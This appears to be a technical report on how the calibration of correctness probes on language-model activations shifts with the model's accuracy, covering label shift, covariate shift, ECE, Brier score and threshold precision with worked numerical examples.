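# How the calibration of answer-correctness probes depends on the model's accuracy

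## Correctness probes, calibration and base rates

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the model's answer to a question is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and the confidence they state on request is often much too high, so researchers look for a better signal inside the network. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained an extra output on a language model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. Most later probes are simpler and leave the language model unchanged.

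People want to use a probe's predicted probability to make decisions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted one probe for each of several models and sent every question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they report matching their strongest model at about 70% lower cost. Because their rule subtracts a cost from a probability, the probability has to be about right, and ranking easier questions above harder ones is not enough.

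### Building a probe

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, roughly 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with short reference answers. A second language model graded each answer as right or wrong, and the team audited 700 samples by hand to check the grader's reliability.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which in this model is a vector of 5,120 numbers. A probe normally uses the activation at one layer and one token. Xi and colleagues compared all the layers and seven token positions, and chose layer 24 of 40 and the last token before the answer begins. This gave them 9,987 training vectors, each graded 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and 73.5% of the grades were 1.

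The last step is to fit a logistic regression to the grades:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, b is a number called the intercept, and p is the score. Fitting looks for the w and b that give high scores to the answers graded 1 and low scores to those graded 0. It also penalises large weights, because with several thousand weights and only ten thousand examples, the probe could otherwise memorise chance patterns in the training set. As a further precaution, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) keeps all answers to one question on the same side of every split when choosing the settings.

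The function σ turns any number into a probability. Its inverse is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), so the formula can also be written as

log-odds of p = w·h + b

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.8 has log-odds of log 4 = 1.39, and a score of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39. The intercept is a constant added to the log-odds of every answer, so raising it by 1 raises them all by 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues left the intercept out of their probes but afterwards applied Platt scaling, a second logistic regression that takes the probe's output as its only input. Platt scaling has its own intercept, so it added a constant back.

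Some probes output a score rather than a probability. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers separately, then scored each new activation by its position along the line through the two averages. These scores can rank questions, but calibration doesn't apply to them until someone converts them into probabilities.

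### Before the answer or after it

The meaning of a probe's score depends on which token's activation the probe reads. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the model's first attempt at a program will pass its unit tests. A probe of this type can pick up superficial cues such as prompt length, which alone predicted the outcome better than chance. The paper therefore also removed the part of each activation that length explains and refitted the probe on the remainder.

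Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, placed their probe after the answer. Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and start again. The team split such reasoning into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, had another language model grade those answers, and probed the activation at the last token of each chunk. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough saved up to 24% of the tokens without loss of accuracy.

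A probe applied before the model answers estimates the chance that this model will answer the question correctly, so two different answers to the same question would get the same score. A later probe can in principle tell them apart, though the position matters less than one might expect. The probe of Xi and colleagues, applied after the reasoning and just before the answer, separated right from wrong attempts at the same question only weakly. It succeeded mostly by separating questions the model could answer from those it could not.

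### The base rate belongs to a model and a question set together

In most classification problems the label is a fact about the input. An email is spam or it isn't, whichever program sorts it. The positive class of a correctness probe is "the model was right", and that is a fact about a question and a model jointly. The base rate, meaning the share of a set of questions that the model answers correctly, therefore changes when either of them changes. Xi and colleagues ran two models on four sets of factual questions and found these base rates:

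| Question set | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 66.4% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 6.1% |

The base rate falls by a factor of eleven from top to bottom, although all four sets contain short factual questions, which someone planning to use a probe might well treat as a single category. It also varies between models on the same set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found accuracies between 10.7% and 44.3% for six models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

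A model's base rate of correct answers can change even when the questions stay the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured a success rate of 86.6% for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at its low reasoning setting and 92.0% at its high one. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 52.5% to 58.3% when they replaced a single answer with a majority vote over five. A stricter grader would presumably change the base rate too, as would filtering the questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set, and kept the same proportions in the training and test halves. This makes the measurements steadier, but it also means that the calibration figures from those splits were measured without any change in base rate between training and testing.

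In this report, the source is the set of questions used to fit the probe, and the target is the set the probe is applied to.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that a score of 0.8 was a mistake.

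The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. Answers are sorted into bins by score, and the share of correct answers in each bin is plotted against the bin's average score. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal. If a bin holds 100 answers with an average score of 0.75 and 60 of them are correct, its point is at (0.75, 0.60), below the diagonal, and the probe is overconfident in that bin.

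Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |sₖ − aₖ|

where bin k holds nₖ of the n answers, sₖ is its average score and aₖ its accuracy. Suppose the bin above, with its gap of 0.15, has one neighbour: 300 answers with an average score of 0.20, of which 25% are correct. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075. On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues report an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on Qwen3-14B and 0.178 for the confidence that the model itself stated.

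ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. ECE also stays above zero on small samples, even when a probe is well calibrated. In a bin of 30 answers that each have an even chance of being right, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between predicted and actual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say their probes have an ECE below 0.1 on questions like those in training, but three of the 24 values in their table are higher, one on MATH and two on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition. Sampling noise may partly explain these higher values.

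A worse problem is that a useless probe can have a perfect ECE. If a model is right 40% of the time and the probe gives every answer a score of 0.4, the ECE is zero, but the scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the grade, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is lowest when the probe reports the true probability, so exaggerating makes it worse. For example, a score of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If 80% of such answers are right, the average is 0.16, and raising the score to 0.9 would increase it to 0.17. But Brier scores are hard to compare between sets with different base rates. A probe that gives every answer the base rate a as its score has a Brier score of a(1−a), which is 0.198 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and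 0.062 on SimpleQA-Verified. The second figure is lower because almost every answer in that set is wrong, not because the probe is more skilled.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in five and lower in one, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and the useless probe that always returns 0.4 also gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

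ECE and AUROC measure different things, so they need not improve together, but both did when Kale fitted the same kind of logistic probe after the answer instead of before it. On factual questions, averaged over five models, the later position lowered the ECE from 0.161 to 0.104 and raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.756.

### Adding a constant to every log-odds

For example, a perfectly calibrated probe might score 100 answers at 0.2, another 100 at 0.5 and another 100 at 0.8, with 20, 50 and 80 correct answers in these groups. We then raise the intercept b by log 4 = 1.39, which adds the same amount to every log-odds.

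| Correct answers out of 100 | Log-odds before | Score before | Log-odds after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 2.77 | 0.94 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the groups, which has not changed, so it stays at 0.77 after the shift. The ECE rises from zero to 0.25, the average of the three gaps (0.30, 0.30 and 0.14). The Brier score rises from 0.19 to 0.26, which is slightly worse than giving every answer a score of 0.5.

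Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues leave their projections unconverted, relying on the fact that any transformation that preserves order gives the same AUROC. This property can mislead anyone who wants to use the scores as probabilities. On new questions, a probe's scores can all be far too high while its AUROC stays the same, and a study that reports only AUROC would not reveal the error.

Comparing the average score with the base rate gives a rough check of calibration without bins. ECE is at least the absolute difference between the two, because the signed gaps in the separate bins, weighted by bin size, add up to the signed difference. In the example, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.75 while half the answers were correct throughout, and the ECE equals the difference of 0.25.

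Suppose a team fits a probe on questions that its model answers correctly 70% of the time, and finds it well calibrated on held-out questions of the same kind. The team then uses the probe on a harder set, where the model is right 40% of the time. If the average score stays near 0.7, the ECE is at least about 0.3. If the average falls to 0.4, the probe may still be calibrated. The result depends on how the harder questions differ from the source questions, and on how much the probe's scores reflect the source accuracy of 70%. About 70% of the source answers that scored 0.7 were correct, but that percentage may be different on the harder set.

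## How a probe absorbs the accuracy of its training questions

The team in the earlier example fitted its probe on questions its model answers correctly 70% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that there are 700 of these source questions and that the probe gives only two scores.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
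| All | 700 | 490 | 210 |

The probe is perfectly calibrated on these questions, since 450 out of 500 is 90% and 40 out of 200 is 20%. This will be the running example.

### Bayes' rule splits a score into two parts

Of the 490 right answers, 450 (91.8%) score 0.9, as do 50 (23.8%) of the 210 wrong answers. A score of 0.9 is therefore 3.86 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, which is its likelihood ratio. Without the score, the odds that an answer is right are 490 to 210, or 2.33. Multiplying 2.33 by 3.86 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

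Bayes' rule gives the same product for any activation h. If πₛ is the base rate on the source questions, then

P(right | h) / P(wrong | h) = πₛ/(1−πₛ) × P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of the score = log(πₛ/(1−πₛ)) + log likelihood ratio

In the example, the first term is log 2.33 = 0.85. The score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which is 0.85 + 1.35, and the score of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39, which is 0.85 − 2.23. The first term does not depend on the answer's activation, so it adds the same constant to every log-odds, like the intercept shift in the previous section.

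The equation also holds for a probe that extracts only some of the information in the activation, as long as the probe is calibrated. If 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, the equation holds for that score, with the likelihood ratio of the score in place of the likelihood ratio of h. The scores of any calibrated probe therefore reflect the source base rate.

This point is old in statistics. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker illustrate it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* with a medical study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy people. A classifier fitted to that study's data gives probabilities based on a 50% disease rate, even if the disease is rare outside the study. Their argument applies to any classifier whose output estimates the probability of class membership, including logistic regression and neural networks.

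In a simple case, the base rate affects only the intercept of a logistic probe. Suppose the activations vary along a single direction, and the position z along it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The log likelihood ratio is then 2z. The ideal probe is σ(2z + 0.85) for a base rate of 70% and σ(2z − 0.41) for a base rate of 40%, with a weight of 2 in both cases.

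The projections of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues contain no base rate, because the two averages used to compute them don't depend on how many answers are correct or incorrect. The base rate enters when someone converts the projections into probabilities.

Separating the prior from the likelihood ratio also shows how a probe's errors change with the model's accuracy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical classifiers, points out that when only the prior changes, an error in the log-odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, if a probe gives 0.95 where 0.90 would be right, the error is 0.05. Replacing the prior for 70% accuracy with the one for 40% changes these probabilities to 0.84 and 0.72, and the error grows to 0.12. A mistake in the likelihood ratio that has little effect on the probability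 for easy questions can therefore have a larger effect for hard ones.

### Fitting makes the average score equal the training accuracy

Bayes' rule describes a calibrated probe. Fitting the intercept in logistic regression produces a weaker property that holds even if the probe is not calibrated.

The procedure looks for the w and b that minimise the log loss,

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1−yᵢ) log(1−pᵢ)]

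where pᵢ is the score of answer i and yᵢ is its grade. For a single answer, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is pᵢ − yᵢ. Raising b by a small amount raises every log-odds by that amount, so the derivative with respect to b is the sum of these differences. At the minimum it has to be zero:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, so Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ yᵢ

Dividing by the number of answers shows that the mean score on the training set equals the model's accuracy on that set. In the example, both are 0.70. In the training set for Xi and colleagues' probe, 73.5% of the answers were right, so the mean training score must be 0.735 if the penalty did not apply to the intercept.

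Actuaries call this the balance property because it makes total predicted claims equal total claims in the data. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the result to Nelder and Wedderburn and stresses that it depends only on the fitting procedure, so it holds for any training sample, however the data arose. It holds even when the activations carry no information about correctness. Then the best fit has weights near zero and an intercept near log(πₛ/(1−πₛ)), and every answer gets a score close to the base rate.

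*Probability calibration*, a page in scikit-learn's documentation, states the equality for logistic regression without a penalty. Probes nearly always have a penalty, but a penalty on the weights w doesn't appear in the derivative with respect to the bias b, so the equality still holds. If the penalty also covers b, the equality is only approximate.

Without an intercept there is no such guarantee. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, compared several ways of recalibrating an image classifier. Using fresh images from the same distribution, they measured how far its average prediction for each class was from the true share of that class. The two methods without intercepts, including the popular temperature scaling, had significantly larger discrepancies than the two with intercepts. With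 two classes, one of the methods with intercepts is the same as Platt scaling, which Lugoloobi and colleagues applied to probes that had no intercept. The base rate in such a probe's scores is the model's accuracy on the questions used for Platt scaling, which may not be the questions used to fit w.

Weighting the training examples also changes a probe's mean score. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes probes fitted on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 1,600 right and 400 wrong, with class weights to offset the imbalance. A weighted fit makes the weighted mean score equal the weighted share of right answers. If the weights give the two groups equal influence, that share is 0.5, and the ordinary mean score need not be 0.80. For instance, if right answers scored 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, the ordinary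 mean would be 0.68. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.93 for one of its probes, but AUROC does not measure the difference between mean score and accuracy.

### Label shift

The team then applies its probe to the harder set, where the model is right 40% of the time. How often answers scored 0.9 are correct there depends on how the activations of right and wrong answers differ from those on the training questions. The simplest assumption is that neither group's activations have changed.

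Under label shift, the base rate changes, but the distribution of activations among right answers stays the same, and so does the distribution among wrong answers. If πₜ is the base rate on the target questions, then πₜ differs from πₛ, while P(h | right) and P(h | wrong) are the same in both sets. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists "prior probability shift" and "class-prior change" as other names for label shift.

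Alexandari and colleagues explain label shift with an epidemic. When a disease spreads, more people have it but its symptoms stay the same, so a person with those symptoms is more likely to have the disease than before. For a correctness probe, label shift means that wrong answers make up a larger share of the harder set but produce the same kinds of activations as before. Deleting right answers at random from a test set creates label shift artificially.

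Harder questions may instead cause covariate shift, the main alternative, in which the probability of a correct answer at each activation stays the same. A calibrated probe that uses all the information in the activation then remains calibrated even though accuracy falls. The rest of this section assumes pure label shift.

Suppose the target set in the example has 1,225 questions. The model gets 490 right, as before, but 735 wrong, 3.5 times as many as before, so its accuracy falls to 40%. Under label shift, the right answers and the wrong answers are each split between the two scores in the same proportions as before. There are still 450 right answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.2, while the number of wrong answers at each score grows by a factor of 3.5.

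| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 625 | 450 | 175 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 40 | 560 | 0.067 |
| All | 1,225 | 490 | 735 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.9 should now be 0.72, and a score of 0.2 should be 0.067. Working in log-odds gives the same numbers. The prior term falls by 1.25, from 0.85 to −0.41. Subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds of the original scores, 2.20 and −1.39, leaves 0.94 and −2.64, which are the log-odds of 0.72 and 0.067.

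The AUROC is 0.84 on both sets because it compares right answers with wrong ones, and the distribution of scores within each group is the same. The uncorrected mean score falls from 0.70 to 0.557 because a larger share of the answers now gets the low score. But accuracy falls to 0.40, so the mean score drops less than half as far as it would need to in order to match.

A better probe of the same kind wouldn't have avoided this. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the source data, which is calibrated on that data, needs a correction once the class proportions change. Calibration error is always defined with respect to some distribution of data, as *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) notes, so a claim that a probe is calibrated is incomplete unless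 it specifies a set of questions.

### How large the calibration error becomes

Under pure label shift, the calibration error of a probe that was calibrated on the source has an exact formula:

ECE = |πₛ − πₜ| × (1 − D)

D is the mean score of right answers minus the mean score of wrong answers. This is the population ECE, the value one would get from unlimited data.

The proof begins with the direction of the error. Let p be a score and q the share of target answers with that score that are right. Bayes' rule gives

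q/(1−q) = r × p/(1−p), where r = [πₜ/(1−πₜ)] / [πₛ/(1−πₛ)]

The factor r is the same for every score. If the target is harder than the source, r is below 1, so q is below p and the probe is overconfident at every score strictly between 0 and 1. If the target is easier, r is above 1 and the probe is underconfident at all of those scores. At scores of exactly 0 or 1, q equals p.

Because all the gaps between p and q have the same sign, none of them cancel, and the average absolute gap equals the absolute value of the average gap. The average of p is the mean score on the target, and the average of q is the target base rate, so

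ECE = |mean target score − πₜ|

In general, this difference is only a lower bound on the ECE, but here it equals the ECE. The choice of bins doesn't affect the result, because gaps with the same sign don't cancel when their scores are merged.

It remains to find the mean target score. Write m₁ for the mean score of right answers and m₀ for the mean score of wrong ones. Label shift leaves both unchanged, so

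mean source score = πₛm₁ + (1−πₛ)m₀

mean target score = πₜm₁ + (1−πₜ)m₀

The first of these equals πₛ, because the probe is calibrated on the source. Subtracting the first line from the second, with D = m₁ − m₀, gives

mean target score = πₛ + (πₜ − πₛ)D

Subtracting πₜ leaves (πₛ − πₜ)(1 − D), and its absolute value is the ECE.

In the example, the 490 right answers have a mean score of (450 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2)/490 = 0.843, and the 210 wrong ones have a mean score of (50 × 0.9 + 160 × 0.2)/210 = 0.367. So D = 0.476, and the formula gives 0.30 × 0.524 = 0.157. The ECE computed directly from the table is also 0.157, since 625 of the 1,225 answers have a gap of 0.18 and the other 600 have a gap of 0.133.

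In *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, Tasche (2014) proved a result equivalent to the one about the mean score, for banks that forecast next year's share of defaulting loans from this year's default probabilities. He concluded that under label shift the average probability understates the change in the default rate, and understates it less when the classifier discriminates better. The step from the mean score to the ECE is this report's own derivation and relies on all the gaps having the same sign.

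In medical statistics, D is called Tjur's coefficient of discrimination. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* gives an example in which age predicts death in hospital. The average predicted probability was 0.331 for patients who died and 0.115 for those who survived, so D is 0.22. Tasche's formula uses the variance of the scores divided by πₛ(1−πₛ) instead of D, but the two are equal for a calibrated probe. In the running example, the variance is 0.10, and 0.10/0.21 is again 0.476.

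For a calibrated probe, the Brier score equals πₛ(1−πₛ)(1−D), so we can estimate D from published figures as 1 − Brier/[πₛ(1−πₛ)]. In the running example, the Brier score on the source is 0.11, so D is 1 − 0.11/0.21, which again gives 0.476. AUROC isn't enough to estimate D because it ignores the size of the differences between scores.

The formula implies that the better a probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the less it depends on the base rate. A useless probe that gives every answer a score of 0.7 has D = 0 and is off by the full difference of 0.30 on the harder set. A perfect probe has D = 1 and no error. The probe with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the previous section had an AUROC of 0.77 but a D of only 0.24, so about three quarters of any change in accuracy would become calibration error.

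Real changes in accuracy can be much larger than 0.30. Qwen3-14B's accuracy falls from 72.9% on TriviaQA to 6.6% on SimpleQA-Verified. If this were a pure label shift, a probe calibrated on TriviaQA, with the same D as in the running example, would have an ECE of about 0.35 on SimpleQA-Verified.

The result holds only if both assumptions do. If the probe was already miscalibrated on the source, the old error and the new one combine and can partly cancel. A probe that was underconfident on easy questions might look better calibrated on hard ones.

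### The precision of a fixed threshold

Many applications use only a threshold on the score, such as "trust answers that score above 0.8". The rule's precision is the share of trusted answers that are right. In the running example, the rule trusts the answers that score 0.9, so its precision is 0.90 on the source and 0.72 on the target.

The formula needs two more quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that pass the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass it. For a base rate π,

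precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

Under label shift the TPR and FPR carry over from one set to another. Here they are 0.918 and 0.238, which gives the following results:

| Base rate | Share of answers trusted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The uncorrected rule accepts fewer answers as the questions get harder, but still far too many. At a base rate of 40%, even the better group is right only 72% of the time, so someone who needs answers that are at least 80% likely to be right shouldn't accept any. The rule accepts 625 of the 1,225 answers, and 175 of those are wrong.

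When the base rate is low, even a useful classifier can have very low precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check whether citations are genuine, calculates that if 2% of citations are faulty, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags as faulty are false alarms. Ranking the tools by detection rate or false positive rate gives the same order at every base rate, so a benchmark can help users pick the right tool without showing how far to trust its flags. These figures are calculated from the formula, not counted in actual use.

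Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured what happens when someone carries precision over from one set to another. Their detector has nothing to do with language models. It looks for economic announcements in the price of stock-market futures, and accepts a time window if the price moves sharply within two minutes. Official calendars show which of the accepted windows really contained an announcement. The team ran the detector on three pools of candidate dates:

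| Pool | Share of dates with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting days | 100% | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month (payroll figures) | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 0.183 |

The detector's average precision on the third pool was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula predicted. If average precision were a fixed property of the detector, the results on the first two pools would have implied 0.955.

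That prediction is a little less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues put each pool's own TPR into the formula. The TPR was 0.90 on Federal Reserve days and, by their counts, about 0.66 in the inflation pool, so the difference between the pools wasn't a pure label shift. With the Federal Reserve TPR, the formula would have given about 0.23 for the inflation pool, which is still far closer to the true value than 0.955.

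Huang and colleagues also explain that a test on an easy pool gives little warning because, when every candidate is true, precision is 1 whatever the FPR. The test therefore can't measure the FPR, which is what matters most when true cases are rare. Correctness probes have the same problem. If a model is right on 95% of 200 validation questions, the team has only ten wrong answers with which to estimate how often a wrong answer passes the threshold.

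## When a change in accuracy breaks calibration and when it does not

In the previous section, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% because wrong answers became more common, and only 72% of the answers that scored 0.9 were right. Accuracy can fall just as far while both scores stay calibrated. This happens if 2 in 7 answers to the harder questions score 0.9, compared with 5 in 7 on the source, and answers with each score are right as often as before.

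| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 0.20 |
| All | 700 | 280 | 420 | 0.40 |

This is covariate shift. The mix of activations changes, but the probability of a right answer given the activation h, P(right | h), stays the same. Label shift changes that probability.

The probe needs no correction here, because its mean score is 0.40 and its ECE is zero. A team that noticed the drop in accuracy might still apply a prior correction, replacing 0.9 with 0.72 and 0.2 with 0.067. This would lower the mean score to 0.25 and raise the ECE to 0.147. Under label shift, the same correction removes an error of 0.157, which is about as much as it adds here if the team wrongly assumes label shift.

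AUROC does not indicate whether a change in accuracy has broken calibration. It stays at 0.84 under label shift even though calibration fails, and it drops to 0.80 in the table above even though calibration holds.

### Ungraded scores fit both explanations

Suppose the team has no grades for the harder set and sees only that 2 in 7 answers score 0.9. If it assumes covariate shift, the accuracy equals the mean score, 40%. If it assumes label shift, 91.8% of right answers and 23.8% of wrong ones score 0.9, as on the source, so the accuracy π has to satisfy

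0.918π + 0.238(1−π) = 2/7

which gives π = 0.07.

| Score | Answers | Right under covariate shift | Right under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 4 |
| All | 700 | 280 (40%) | 49 (7%) |

An answer that scores 0.9 is right 90% of the time in one case and 22.5% of the time in the other. Both cases produce exactly the same scores, so we can't distinguish them from the scores alone. Collecting more ungraded answers would make the 2 in 7 figure more precise, but we still couldn't determine which case is true.

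*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the target inputs perfectly can work out a classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled target data only if some assumption about the shift fixes the probability of each label given the input. In the paper's example, each class's inputs follow their own bell curve, and the target mixes the two curves in new proportions. Covariate shift and label shift then imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that is right under one is wrong under the other.

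### Covariate shift in the activations may not carry over to the scores

A probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score. Under label shift, the distribution of those numbers within each class stays the same, so the distribution of the score within each class does too. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this holds for anything computed from the inputs.

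Calibration is more fragile under covariate shift. Suppose that half of the 500 source answers scoring 0.9 are about history and all of those are right, while the other half are about chemistry and 80% of those are right. Together they are right 90% of the time, so the score is calibrated. Now suppose the target contains only the chemistry questions. If the activations distinguish the two subjects, P(right | h) hasn't changed, but answers scoring 0.9 are right only 80% of the time because the score averaged over the difference between the subjects.

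*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves that covariate shift carries over to a reduced variable under every new mix of inputs only if that variable keeps all the inputs' information about the label. The proof assumes that the target has no kinds of input that were absent from the source. A linear probe on one layer is unlikely to keep all of that information.

Applying a threshold discards even more information about the scores. Suppose a rule accepts answers that score above 0.8, and on the source most of those score around 0.95. If most of them score around 0.82 on the target, the rule's precision falls even though each score still matches the fraction of answers that are correct. The running example avoids this only because its probe has only one possible score above the threshold.

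A fitted classifier may need to change even when P(label | input) stays the same, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. With limited data, fitting favours simple functions that work well where the source has many examples. If the target has more hard questions, a probe fitted mostly on easy ones may work poorly on their activations.

### What stays fixed when the questions change

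The examples below apply the definitions to particular changes in a question set. The numbers are invented, and the conclusions come from reasoning, not measurement.

**A dataset resampled by correctness.** Keeping all 210 wrong source answers and a random 140 of the 490 right ones lowers accuracy to 40%. This is the artificial label shift mentioned earlier, and prior correction is appropriate because the selection depends only on whether an answer was graded right or wrong.

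Selecting answers by their score changes accuracy without breaking calibration. If a team sends only the answers that scored 0.2 to human reviewers, accuracy in that batch is 20%, far below the source's 70%. But because the selection depends only on the score, the share of correct answers at that score stays the same. Correcting the scores for the batch's low accuracy would count the same evidence twice.

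**Harder questions with less certain right answers.** When a model solves a difficult problem, its activation can still resemble those from other difficult problems, many of which it gets wrong. Right answers then score lower than on the source, so P(h | right) has changed, which rules out label shift. In the covariate-shift table above, 64% of right answers score 0.9, compared with 92% on the source. P(right | h) can stay fixed if the source already contained problems like these and the target has more of them. If the new problems are harder than anything in the source, there is no particular reason to expect P(right | h) to stay fixed.

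**A subject with common misconceptions.** In some subjects a model may have learned a popular error, so its wrong answers have activations like those of right answers. Suppose accuracy is 40%, right answers are split between the scores as before, and half of the wrong answers now score 0.9, up from 24%. P(h | right) stays the same, but P(h | wrong) changes. P(right | h) changes too, since only 55% of answers scoring 0.9 are now right.

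This case is worse than the earlier ones because the scores barely change. The mean score is 0.67, close to the source's 0.70. From the ungraded scores, a team would estimate an accuracy of 67% if it assumed covariate shift or 63% if it assumed label shift. The true accuracy can therefore lie outside the range between the two estimates.

**A new question format.** Rewording free-response questions as multiple choice might add roughly the same vector to every activation, whether or not the answer is right. Both class distributions would then shift, and the log-odds of every score would change by a constant. If that constant were −1.25, answers that used to score 0.9 would score 0.72 while still being right 90% of the time. The probe would lose its calibration with no change in accuracy, so a prior correction based on accuracy would leave the scores unchanged. Multiple choice also changes P(h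 | right) by making guessing easier. With four options, a quarter of blind guesses are right, so some right answers have activations typical of wrong ones.

### Does correctness cause the activations?

Researchers often choose between the two assumptions by asking which variable causes the other. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect doesn't depend on how often each cause occurs. If a classifier predicts an effect from its cause, a change in the input distribution is then no reason to expect P(label | input) to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences, where the sequences differ between species but the basic splicing machinery is much the same.

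Many classifiers predict causes from effects, which is called the anticausal direction. When someone writes the digit 7, the intention produces the image, and sevens look the same however often people write them, so label shift is the natural assumption. The same applies to the epidemic in the previous section because diseases cause symptoms, as Lipton and colleagues point out. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states that one should expect the conditional distribution to stay unchanged only in the causal direction, from cause to effect.

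The usual causal argument for label shift assumes that the label causes the features, as a disease causes a cough. This argument doesn't apply directly to correctness probes, because correctness is the result of comparing an answer with a reference, which happens outside the model and after the activation exists.

For a probe applied before the answer, covariate shift has the better causal argument, because the activation helps produce the answer that is graded. But the question also affects the grade through activations at other tokens and layers, and by determining which answer is right. Two questions with the same activation at the probed position can therefore have different chances of a right answer. For a probe applied after the answer, the activation and the grade both depend on the question and the answer text, but neither causes the other.

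The argument does not cover unobserved causes shared by the inputs and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues assume there are none. Lipton and colleagues say that when such causes exist, neither covariate shift nor label shift holds exactly, though label shift may still be a good approximation. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) deals with inputs that are partly causes and partly effects of the label. In that case, covariate shift holds only if the change of setting does not act directly on the effects. A new question format would violate this kind of condition, because it acts directly on the activations.

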